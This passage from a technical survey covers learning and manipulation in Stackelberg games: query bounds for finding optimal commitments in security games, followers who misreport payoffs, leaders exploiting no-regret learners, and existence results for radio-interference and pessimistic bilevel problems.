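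The defender's expected losses over those nine attacks total 6.2, compared with 4.5 if it had covered the targets equally and 2.25 if it had known the right coverage from the start. It needs seven more attacks at the right coverage before its total expected loss falls below that of equal coverage. Researchers studying this problem mostly count attacks, or queries, and ignore how much the defender loses in each one.

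### How many queries larger games need

In a game with more actions, the commitments that lead to a particular response form a region with flat sides. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gives an algorithm that finds the boundaries between these regions. It repeatedly bisects the line between two commitments that led to different responses until it finds a point on a boundary, then finds enough nearby points to work out the whole boundary. Once it has all the boundaries, it computes the leader's best commitment in each region and picks the best of these.

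With $d$ leader actions and $k$ follower actions, the number of queries is of the order of

$$\frac{k \log k}{\varepsilon} + d k^2 L.$$

Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the solution exactly, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of all commitments that a region may occupy. The first term is the number of queries needed to find each region by random sampling, which can be exponential if some region is tiny. Letchford and colleagues therefore ignore regions smaller than $\varepsilon$. They also assume that no two boundaries coincide, and that the follower is either myopic or replaced each round.

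Security games add another difficulty, since ten patrols can guard 50 targets in about ten billion ways. The method of Letchford and colleagues can therefore need exponentially many queries, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) point out in *Commitment Without Regrets*. But the attacker's choice depends only on how likely each of the 50 targets is to be guarded. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, gave an algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in the size of the security game itself. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, and Haghtalab and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, then reduced the number further.

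| | Queries for $n$ targets, up to a constant factor | Effect of doubling the number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues (2014) | $n^{6.5}L$ | about 90 times as many |
| Peng and colleagues (2019) | $n^3L$ | 8 times as many |
| Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) | $n^2L$ | 4 times as many |

If the defender accepts an approximate answer, the method of Haghtalab and colleagues needs only about $nL$ queries, apart from logarithmic factors.

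Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this well in every Stackelberg game, because the number of queries must grow exponentially when both players' numbers of actions grow together. It stays polynomial if one of those numbers is fixed. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for its own algorithm that includes the binomial coefficient $\binom{d+k}{d}$, an upper limit on the number of corners a region can have. This coefficient is 231 with 2 leader actions and 20 follower actions, but about 138 billion with 20 of each.

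Bacchiocchi and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier algorithm, which picks commitments at random without limiting their precision. A bisection can therefore start extremely close to a boundary and take exponentially many steps. Their algorithm avoids this by drawing commitments from a grid of limited precision. It also tests points slightly inside a region's corners, because at the corners the follower may be indifferent and its response reveals little. In return, the algorithm succeeds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and higher probabilities take more queries.

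A defender may also face a different attacker each time. Balcan and colleagues assume that the attackers come from a known list of types, in whatever order is worst for the defender. They measure regret, the gap between the defender's total payoff and what the best fixed coverage would have earned against the same attackers. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. If it learns only which target was attacked, the bound is $T^{2/3}$. In both cases the average regret per round falls toward zero, but halving its bound takes four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second. With no limit on the possible types, regret can keep growing in proportion to $T$.

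Later work makes this approach more practical. In *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, Harris, Wu and Balcan let the players account for conditions such as weather and traffic. In *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Chen, Ji and Han (2026) propose a more efficient algorithm that computes the best strategy against past attackers after adding random perturbations.

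### An attacker who hides its preferences

Letchford and colleagues assumed a myopic or constantly changing follower because one who planned ahead and stayed in the game might mislead the leader. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game responds to every trial as if A were worth only 1 to it, the same as B. The defender then learns to cover each target half the time. The attacker strikes A and gets 1.5 instead of 0.75, while the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Gan, Guo and colleagues point out that the defender can't detect the deception as long as the attacker keeps acting on the false values, because an attacker who really had those values would behave the same way.

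The attacker gives up some payoff while the defender is learning. When the defender covers A with probability 0.625, for example, the attacker has to strike B for a payoff of 0.625, although striking A would earn it 1.125. Over nine rounds of bisection, it earns 1.75 less than it would by responding honestly. It recovers that loss by the third attack after the defender settles on equal coverage.

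The attacker gains less from other lies. If it pretends that A is worth twice as much as B, the defender covers A two thirds of the time and the attacker gets only 1. If it pretends to prefer B, the defender covers B more than A and adjusts the coverage slightly so that the attacker has to strike B to keep up the pretence, which gets it less than 0.5.

Equal coverage is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the smallest loss in the worst case. Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in every security game the attacker has an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, every optimal lie leads to it. One such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum, with the attacker gaining exactly what the defender loses. The defender gains nothing from learning, because it can compute its maximin strategy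 from its own payoffs.

In Stackelberg games generally, a follower can use false payoffs to induce any pair of a commitment and a response that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, as Birmpas, Gan and colleagues prove (*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, 2020). The follower threatens to respond harmfully to any other commitment that might tempt the leader. The harder part of the proof is finding false payoffs that make the leader choose the desired commitment. The follower can do this in polynomial time.

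The two-by-two game from the beginning shows how much a follower can gain by misrepresenting its payoffs. An honest column player gets 2/3 when the row player commits to its best mixture. Suppose the column player pretends to get 1.99 at (Up, Left), where it really gets 0. It then seems to prefer Right only if the row player plays Up at least 99% of the time. The row player therefore commits to playing Up that often and gets 3.01 instead of 3.67, while the column player gets 1.98.

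To plan such a lie, the follower has to know the leader's payoffs or learn enough about them. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that the follower can find its best lie with a polynomial number of false payoff reports, observing the leader's commitment after each one. But this works only if the leader treats each report as coming from a new follower. That is plausible on an online platform where one user can open many accounts, but less so for an attacker who can send a signal only by striking a target. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, instead study attackers who plan a series of attacks to mislead a defender that is learning their behaviour.

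Deception can also help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an honest follower would always defect, leaving both players with −2. If the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation and the leader can commit only to a single action, the leader cooperates and both get −1. Deception is unlikely to help the leader in a security game because the two sides' interests are too opposed.

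### Making honesty pay

The attacker's lie works because the defender always uses the coverage that looks best given what it has learned. The defender can instead commit to a policy, a rule that sets the coverage for each type of attacker it might seem to face.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows that the attacker values A either 3 times as much as B or the same. If the attacker behaves like the first type, the defender covers A slightly less than 75% of the time. If it behaves like the second, the defender covers A slightly more than 50% of the time. An attacker of the first type now has to strike B to pass as the second, and it gets about 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it would get by being honest. The second type also does better by being honest. The defender loses about 0.25 to the first type and 0.5 to the second, the same as if it knew their preferences.

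The adjustment has to depend on what the attacker seems to want. Gan, Guo and colleagues give the example of a defender who always covers target B one percentage point less than the coverage it has learned. This removes the attacker's reason to pretend the targets are equally valuable, but the attacker can now exaggerate the value of A. If it pretends A is worth nine times as much as B, the defender covers A 90% of the time and B only 9%, so the attacker strikes B and gets 0.91.

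Gan, Xu and colleagues show that in general Stackelberg games, even roughly approximating the best policy is computationally intractable, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomize among strategies for each reported type and considers only policies under which the follower always does best by reporting its type honestly.

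The problem is easier in security games, where Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a finite list of attacker types. It measures the defender's payoff against each type as a share of what the defender would get if that type were honest, and maximises the smallest share. The resulting policy also gives every type a reason to be honest.

One suggestion for a defender that doesn't know the possible attacker types is to keep the learned coverage but randomize which of the attacker's equally good targets it steers the attacker toward. It chooses target $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varphi u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the defender's own payoff from a strike there and $\varphi$ controls how strongly it favours targets with higher payoffs. In the two-target game with $\varphi = 10$, the defender's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.46, and the attacker's best lie brings it 1.15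 instead of 1.5, which is still more than it would get by being honest.

Such a policy works only if the attacker knows it and notices small differences in coverage. The attacker must also keep acting on its false values after the defender has settled on a coverage. If it stopped pretending in the two-target game and struck A at 50% coverage, it would get 1.5 despite the policy. Gan, Guo and colleagues leave this out of their model because the defender would then notice the deception and the interaction would become more complicated.

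In their simulations with 100 randomly generated attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss was much larger when the types included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types could then imitate it. In that case, the defender sometimes earned almost as much under the best policy as it would have against honest attackers, and the randomized rule usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best policy.

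## A rival who learns over many rounds

Unlike the attacker in the security game, who knows the coverage before striking, other followers have to judge from experience. A company that bids for advertising space beside search results, for example, may know only which of its past bids won and what they cost. Its next bid then depends on everything the seller has done so far, and a seller who understands this can plan for it.

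### Regret and swap regret

Regret, which measured a defender's performance against changing attackers, can also measure how well a follower learns. If the leader plays $a^1, \dots, a^T$ over $T$ rounds and the follower plays $b^1, \dots, b^T$, the follower's regret is

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_2(a^t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_2(a^t, b^t).$$

Regret is measured against the best fixed choice, as it was for the defender. A learning rule is no-regret if regret per round falls toward zero as $T$ grows, whatever the leader does.

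Many no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning they almost never pick an action that would have earned much less so far than the best one. Multiplicative weights, a common example, picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the total the action would have earned so far and $\eta$ controls how strongly the learner reacts. Fictitious play, the counting rule from the two-by-two game, is also mean-based because it always picks the action with the highest total, but it doesn't guarantee low regret.

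Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action the follower chose and calculates how much more a different action would have earned in each group.

### Training the follower first

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a game in which a leader can earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against a mean-based learner. In a version with round numbers, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

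| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but a follower who expects Bottom chooses Middle. If the leader commits to Bottom with probability $q$, the follower expects $2q-1$ from Middle and 0 from Right, so it switches to Middle once $q$ exceeds 1/2. At $q = 1/2$, the leader averages 0 against Right, and no other commitment gives it more, so its Stackelberg payoff is 0.

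Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the follower uses fictitious play. The leader plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Leader earns | Follower's totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

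The leader averages 0.9 per round. From round 501 on, Middle is the follower's best response, but it did so badly in the first 500 rounds that its total payoff doesn't catch up until the game is over. As the 0.1 in the table shrinks, the follower abandons Left sooner and the leader's average approaches 1. Deng and colleagues prove that this strategy works against any mean-based learner.

The follower has no regret, because it earned 0 and no single action played in every round would have earned it more. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 450. In a game twice as long, its swap regret would be 900.

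The leader has to know when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the follower would switch to Middle and the leader would lose 2 per round. Getting the follower back to Left would then take 4,500 rounds of Top, at a loss of 2 each, because Left would be 450 behind and gains only 0.1 each time the leader plays Top.

### Selling to a bidder who learns

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) had already found a similar effect in repeated sales in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*. In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 0.25 in half the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. A fixed price of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 brings in 0.25 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed price does better.

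The buyer can bid 0 or 1, and keeps a separate record of how each bid has done at each value. The seller can earn more by giving the item away whenever the buyer bids 1 in the first 600 rounds, and charging 1 after that.

- At a value of 0.25, bidding 1 gained the buyer 0.25 each time during the free rounds and now loses it 0.75, so the earlier gains last for about 200 more rounds.
- At a value of 0.5, the buyer gained 0.5 each time and now loses 0.5, so it keeps buying to the end.
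- At a value of 1, it never pays more than the item is worth to it.

The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the seller would earn with a fixed price. By offering more possible bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each, the seller can earn almost 600, the full value of the items to the buyer, without knowing how often the buyer has each value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers.

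A buyer can partly protect itself by never bidding more than it values the item. Even then, the seller can earn 350 by lowering the minimum bid over time. A bid of 0.5 always wins, and the buyer pays 0.5, while a bid of 0.25 starts winning only after round 400. A buyer who values the item at 1 keeps bidding 0.5 to the end, because the total payoff from bidding 0.25 never overtakes the total from bidding 0.5.

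Braverman and colleagues cite a study of the Bing search engine in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. That makes the problem relevant to real auctions, but it doesn't show that those advertisers used mean-based algorithms, the kind the seller exploits here.

### When the leader can't beat the Stackelberg payoff

A leader who knows the game can average roughly its Stackelberg payoff or more per round against any no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove this for games in which no follower action is weakly dominated, meaning that no action has an alternative that does at least as well against everything the leader might play. The leader repeats its Stackelberg commitment, adjusted slightly so that the follower has only one best response. Any other action then gives the follower a lower payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose such actions only in a share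 of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

The leader also provably can't earn more than this, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero, if the follower has no swap regret or only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

For swap regret, the proof starts with all the rounds in which the follower played some frequently used action $b$. The frequencies of the leader's actions in those rounds define a mixed strategy. If the follower has no swap regret, $b$ must be close to a best response to that strategy. The leader could have committed to the same strategy in a one-shot game, so its average payoff over those rounds can't be much above its Stackelberg payoff. The same holds for every other action the follower used often.

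A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. If the learner replaced the first action with the second throughout, it would play the second in every round, and low regret already rules out a large gain from that. The same holds for the reverse replacement, and the gain from making both replacements is the sum of the two gains. In the two-by-two game at the beginning, the column player has two actions, so no long-run plan can earn the row player more than $11/3$ per round against a no-regret learner.

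The buyer in the auction needs a different safeguard, because its best bid depends on its value. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning rule that also compares the buyer's bids at each value with the bids it made at lower values. In the example, the buyer lost 0.5 each time it bought at a value of 0.5 after round 800, although it had already stopped buying at a value of 0.25. The seller can earn no more from a buyer who uses the new rule than it would by setting the best fixed price.

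Avoiding swap regret protects a player from this kind of exploitation, but it may not be the player's best strategy. If both players avoid swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of the players would earn more by playing its Stackelberg strategy instead. That player has to know or learn the other's payoffs first.

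### Finding the best plan

The plan in the three-column game is easy to find because only two of the leader's actions matter. In general, the leader must track the follower's total for each action and steer those totals over the whole game. Deng and colleagues formulated this as a control problem but left open how to solve it.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the leader's best plan in every game against a follower who uses multiplicative weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In some games, any such algorithm must fall short of the best plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Otherwise it could find nearly optimal travelling-salesman tours when every distance is 1 or 2, a problem that is hard even to approximate closely.

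Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that the leader's problem stays hard even when the leader can mix its actions in each round, although mixing makes the one-shot Stackelberg strategy easy to compute. The problem is still hard if the leader only has to come close to the best plan that doesn't use mixing. Their result covers every deterministic mean-based learner that becomes precise enough as the game gets longer.

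In the game they construct, the leader must raise the follower's total for an action before it can benefit from that action, much as it played Top to prepare the follower in the example above. Some pairs of these increases conflict, and if the leader makes both, the follower moves to actions that give the leader nothing. Choosing a good set of increases then amounts to finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected, another problem that is hard to approximate.

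These are worst-case results for games with many actions. Assos and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for special cases, such as games with two actions per player and learners with a short memory. Despite these results, a leader may still beat its Stackelberg payoff with a plan that is far from optimal.

In zero-sum games, a simple plan is almost optimal. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have the leader predict the follower's probabilities for the next round and play a best response to them. In rock-paper-scissors, if the follower will play rock with probability 40% and paper and scissors with probability 30% each, paper earns the leader 0.1 on average. A best response never earns less than the value of the game, which is the payoff per round that the leader can guarantee itself and is zero here. No plan can earn more than that value plus the follower's regret. Myopic play is therefore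 within the follower's regret of the best possible plan, and the gap per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

Where exact planning is impractical, a leader can search for a good strategy by trial and error in simulation. Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, train a leader by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. They include the followers' learning in the simulation, so training also counts how the leader's choices change the followers' behaviour. In one experiment, an online platform learned which sellers to display while the sellers' pricing algorithms adapted, and buyers' average gain from trade was 8.4% higher than under the best fixed price cap. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also show that if training counts only the leader's direct effect on its reward, an update can make the leader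 worse off.

### When the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs

The defender in the two-target game could find the right coverage by bisection because the attacker responded to each new coverage at once. A mean-based learner responds to the average of everything the leader has done, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones.

Suppose the leader has ten actions and can identify the follower's best response to an action only when that action makes up at least 90% of its history. The first test takes one round, the second takes nine more, and the third takes 90 more. The tenth ends after a billion rounds in total. Brown and colleagues construct games with this property by giving the follower safe actions, which it prefers unless the leader's history is concentrated on a single action. Against one mean-based learner, the number of rounds the leader needs to get close to its Stackelberg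 payoff grows exponentially with its number of actions.

In the same games, the leader needs only a polynomial number of rounds to learn if the follower has no swap regret. The leader can also learn quickly from a follower whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game, at least in games where each response is best against a reasonably large share of commitments. Such a follower can't let old experience outweigh recent rounds for long. A long memory can thus make a follower easier to exploit when the leader knows the follower's payoffs, but it can also make those payoffs harder to learn.

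Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, avoid large shifts in the history by looking for a local optimum, a mixture that small changes can't improve much for the leader. Their algorithm moves the average of the leader's past play in small steps. When it reaches a point where the follower's response changes, it checks whether the leader would do better on the other side. Under assumptions that exclude specially constructed games, the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the game but grows exponentially as the leader demands more accuracy, which they prove is unavoidable.

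A local optimum can be much worse than the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the two-by-two game, a row player who plays Up with probability $p$ earns $2-p$ while $p$ is below 1/3, so small steps away from the Nash equilibrium lower the payoff. A local search that starts there stays at 2 and misses the $11/3$ available at $p = 1/3$. In security games, however, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang show that every local optimum gives the defender its full Stackelberg payoff.

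### A patient follower

None of these learners tries to influence what the leader does next. A patient follower may choose a worse action now to mislead the leader, as the attacker did when it pretended to value both targets equally. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab and colleagues make such lies less attractive by having the leader react slowly.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each round counts $\delta$ times as much to the follower as the one before. If the leader ignores what the follower does now for the next $D$ rounds, everything the follower could gain by lying is worth at most

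$$\frac{\delta^D}{1-\delta}$$

today. The follower therefore won't give up more than this in any round. To keep the sacrifice below 0.01, their formula sets the delay at 11 rounds for $\delta = 0.5$, 70 for $\delta = 0.9$ and 922 for $\delta = 0.99$.

In the two-target game, the attacker's lie raised its payoff from 0.75 to 1.5 per attack. If it can gain no more than that per attack and $\delta$ is 0.9, the benefit after a delay of $D$ rounds is worth $7.5 \times 0.9^D$. With a delay of 26 rounds, this is less than the 0.5 the attacker gave up by striking B when the defender covered A with probability 0.625. Lying can still benefit the attacker when the two targets are nearly equally attractive, which here means when the defender covers A with probability between about 0.63 and 0.87. A 50-round delay narrows that range to 0.74 to 0.76.

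Since the attacker still loses little by telling some lies, the defender also needs a search method that tolerates wrong answers near the point of indifference. A single wrong answer can make ordinary bisection discard the half that contains the right coverage. Haghtalab and colleagues give a method for security games that leaves a margin for such errors.

Waiting also increases the defender's loss, because the defender keeps using poor coverages for longer. The simplest way to add a delay is to run $D$ copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the total loss by $D$. Collecting responses in batches and updating after each batch adds less loss. In security games, the follower's patience then adds to the defender's regret instead of multiplying it.

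### When both players plan ahead

Delay works because the follower cares less about the future than the leader does. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit.

The simplest case where a leader can't profit from learning is a sale to a patient buyer with a fixed private value. Suppose the buyer is equally likely to value an item at 1 or at 0.4, and the seller offers one in each of ten rounds. A fixed price of 1 earns the seller 5 on average. Against a myopic buyer, the seller could earn an average of 6.8 by starting at 1 and dropping to 0.4 after a refusal. But a patient buyer who values the item at 1 refuses once and then saves 0.6 in each of the next nine rounds, so the seller earns only 3.6. In general, no policy of changing the price against such a buyer earns more than the best fixed price. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert,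 Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this result the No Learning Theorem.

In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) find a similar obstacle when neither player has a special role. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither would gain by switching. One player knows which game it is, while the other has only an imperfect clue. There is always an equilibrium that gives the informed player its Stackelberg payoff, but in some games no equilibrium gives the other player its own Stackelberg payoff, even if its clue is almost always right.

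The proof uses two games in which the less informed player has identical payoffs, so it can't tell from its own results which one it is playing. It would want to lead differently in each, but the informed player prefers the outcome of the first game in both. If the less informed player responded to what it learned, the informed player would always act as if they were playing the first game.

In some equilibria, the less informed player learns which game it is in, but it can't use that knowledge to get its Stackelberg payoff without giving the other player a reason to hide the information. It could get that payoff if it learned from an outside source that became more accurate over time.

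Albert and colleagues find that learning usually helps a leader who can commit to a policy for the whole game, even when the follower is as patient as the leader. They study randomly generated games in which the leader knows the possible follower types and how likely each is. As the number of types grows, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches 1. Gaining here means beating the best fixed strategy, which is a lower standard than the one in *Is Knowledge Power?*, where the leader has to do as well as if it knew the follower's type.

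Commitment matters here because the follower has to trust that the leader won't use everything it learns. If the leader can't commit, a worker who expects a good month to lead to higher targets has a reason to produce less. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

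## Whether the foresighted transmitter has a best allocation

A player with finitely many options always has a best one, but a transmitter can divide its power in infinitely many ways, so it may have no best choice. Similarly, there is no largest number below 1, because there is always a larger one that is still below 1.

Su and van der Schaar prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists in the radio game if interference is weak enough. For each bin $f$ they form a matrix $A^f$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the strength of transmitter $i$'s signal at receiver $j$, relative to the signal that receiver wants, and the diagonal entries are zero. They require

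$$\|A^f\|_2 < 1 \quad \text{for every bin } f,$$

where the norm $\|A^f\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If $K$ transmitters all interfere with each other at strength $g$, the norm is $(K-1)g$. Three transmitters at strength 0.25 meet the condition with a norm of 0.5, while five have a norm of exactly 1 and fail it.

Their proof has two steps. First, the leader's rate can't exceed $R_1^{\max}$, the rate it would get with no interference. Second, the followers treat the leader's signal as noise, and their own part of the matrix also has a norm below 1, so each leader allocation $a_1$ leads to exactly one follower equilibrium. Therefore

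$$0 \le U_1(a_1, NE(a_1)) \le R_1^{\max} \quad \text{for every } a_1 \in A_1,$$

and Su and van der Schaar conclude that some allocation gives the leader the least upper bound of these rates.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the two steps. For example, a payoff that equals $x$ for $0 \le x < 1$ and 0 at $x = 1$ is bounded but has no maximum. The leader's rate could also lack a maximum if the followers' powers changed abruptly at some allocation. The theorem is correct, but its proof also has to rule out such changes.

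### Why the followers have only one equilibrium

The followers have at least one equilibrium, however strong the interference. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009) points out that the water-filling game always has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, and that uniqueness is a much harder question.

The norm condition settles whether the foresighted transmitter has a best allocation through a geometric property of water-filling. Let $I$ be the list of noise-plus-interference levels that a follower faces. The follower's water-filling response is the projection of $-I$ onto the set of allocations that use its full power budget, meaning the allocation in that set closest to $-I$. *Competitive Design of Multiuser MIMO Systems based on Game Theory* (2008) uses this interpretation to derive uniqueness. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther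 apart.

Suppose the followers had two equilibria a distance $d$ apart, and let $\rho$ be the largest norm of their own matrices over all bins. The interference they face would differ by at most $\rho d$, and so would their responses. At an equilibrium the followers' allocations are their responses, so $d \le \rho d$. If $\rho < 1$, then $d = 0$ and the two equilibria are the same.

The same reasoning shows that the followers converge to their equilibrium. If they all adjust at once, their distance from it shrinks each round to at most $\rho$ times its previous value. *Asynchronous Iterative Waterfilling for Gaussian Frequency-Selective Interference Channels* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) gives conditions under which users converge even if some adjust more often than others or rely on outdated measurements.

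A single follower has only one best response because its rate is strictly concave in its own powers, so uniqueness doesn't require the norm condition.

### Closing the gap

Let the leader's allocations $a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}, \dots$ approach $a$, and suppose the follower equilibria $b^{(n)} = NE(a^{(n)})$ approach some $b$. For each follower $j$ and each allocation $z$ within its budget,

$$R_j(a^{(n)}, b^{(n)}) \ge R_j(a^{(n)}, z, b_{-j}^{(n)}).$$

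Every bin has some noise, so the rate formula never divides by zero and the rates are continuous. The inequality therefore still holds in the limit, with $a$ and $b$ in place of $a^{(n)}$ and $b^{(n)}$, so $b$ is a follower equilibrium for $a$. This means that the map from leader allocations to follower equilibria has a closed graph.

A function with a closed graph can still be discontinuous. For example, the function that equals $1/x$ for positive $x$ and 0 at $x = 0$ has a closed graph, but it grows without bound as $x$ approaches 0. The followers' powers can't grow this way because their budgets confine them to a compact (closed and bounded) set.

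Suppose $NE(a^{(n)})$ did not approach $NE(a)$. Infinitely many of these equilibria would then stay at least some fixed distance from $NE(a)$. Since they lie in a compact set, a subsequence of them would converge to a point $b$. Because the graph is closed, $b$ would be a follower equilibrium for $a$. The only such equilibrium is $NE(a)$, but $b$ is at least that fixed distance from it, which is a contradiction. The followers' response is therefore continuous in the leader's allocation, and so is the leader's rate $U_1(a_1, NE(a_1))$. The leader's allocations also form a compact set, so this rate has a maximum.

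The limit step relies on each transmitter having its own power budget. Because no constraint couples the transmitters' allocations, the leader can change which allocations a follower prefers but not which ones it can choose. Any allocation $z$ that a follower can choose when the leader chooses $a$ is therefore also available at every $a^{(n)}$.

The argument also applies outside radio. In *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization*, Caruso, Lignola and Morgan (2019) state that a leader facing one follower has a best choice if both action sets are compact, both payoffs are continuous and the follower's best response is always unique. They also report that if the leader has to estimate the payoffs and its estimates converge to the true ones, any limit of the choices it computes is a best choice under the true payoffs.

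### A follower with several best responses

Suppose the leader picks $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives $y - x$, while the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 and receives $xy$. Raising $x$ directly reduces the leader's payoff but makes a high $y$ more worthwhile for the follower.

| Leader's choice | Follower's best responses | Leader's payoff at best | Leader's payoff at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | any $y$ | 1 | 0 |
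| $x > 0$ | $y = 1$ | $1 - x$ | $1 - x$ |

In the optimistic version, the leader assumes that an indifferent follower picks the response that is best for the leader. It chooses $x = 0$, expects $y = 1$ and gets a payoff of 1. In the pessimistic version, the leader assumes that the follower picks the best response that is worst for the leader. It expects a payoff of 0 from $x = 0$ and $1 - x$ from any positive $x$, so it has no best allocation, because a smaller positive $x$ always gives a higher payoff.

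If $BR_2(a_1)$ now stands for the set of the follower's best responses, the two versions are

$$\max_{a_1} \max_{a_2 \in BR_2(a_1)} U_1(a_1, a_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_1} \min_{a_2 \in BR_2(a_1)} U_1(a_1, a_2).$$

Leitmann introduced the pessimistic version in 1978, and Loridan and Morgan later studied how to approximate it.

If the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, an optimistic solution exists. The pairs $(a_1, a_2)$ in which $a_2$ is a best response to $a_1$ form a closed set, by the same limit argument as before. This set is therefore compact, so the leader's payoff has a maximum on it.

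The pessimistic version needs a further condition, because extra best responses can appear at a single point. In the example, $y = 0$ is a best response to $x = 0$, but no best response to a small positive $x$ is near it. The leader's worst-case payoff therefore drops from almost 1 to 0 at $x = 0$. This cannot happen if every best response to $a_1$ is the limit of best responses to any sequence of choices approaching $a_1$. This property is called lower semicontinuity.

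*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes two settings where it holds: linear problems, and problems in which the follower may fall slightly short of its best payoff. The example above isn't linear, because the follower's payoff multiplies the two players' choices. Outside these settings, authors often assume what they need. *Applicability of the MPCC approach to Zeng reformulations* (2026), for example, assumes that the leader's worst-case objective has no jumps of the harmful kind. Rewriting the two-level problem as an ordinary optimisation problem doesn't necessarily help either. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) gives an example whose best value is never reached, either before or after the rewriting.

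The earlier games in which the leader relied on a tie have the same problem. In the two-by-two game, a pessimistic row player wants the probability of Up to be above one third but as close to it as possible, so it has no best mixture.

Even a slightly pessimistic leader may have no best choice. Aboussoror and Loridan (1995), in *Strong-Weak Stackelberg Problems in Finite Dimensional Spaces*, study problems that combine the two versions, including one where the leader gives weight $\alpha$ to the best case and $1 - \alpha$ to the worst. In the example above, this leader values $x = 0$ at $\alpha$. Unless $\alpha = 1$, the leader prefers a small enough positive $x$ to $x = 0$ and again has no best choice.

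### Repairing the pessimistic version

The leader in the example loses little in practice, since $x = 0.001$ guarantees it 0.999. But a program that searches for the optimum can get closer and closer to $x = 0$ and finally report 0, and a leader who chose that allocation might get nothing.

One repair is to assume that the follower may choose any response within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff. In the example, a follower facing $x > \varepsilon$ might then choose any $y$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon/x$, and the leader's worst-case payoff is

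$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{x} - x.$$

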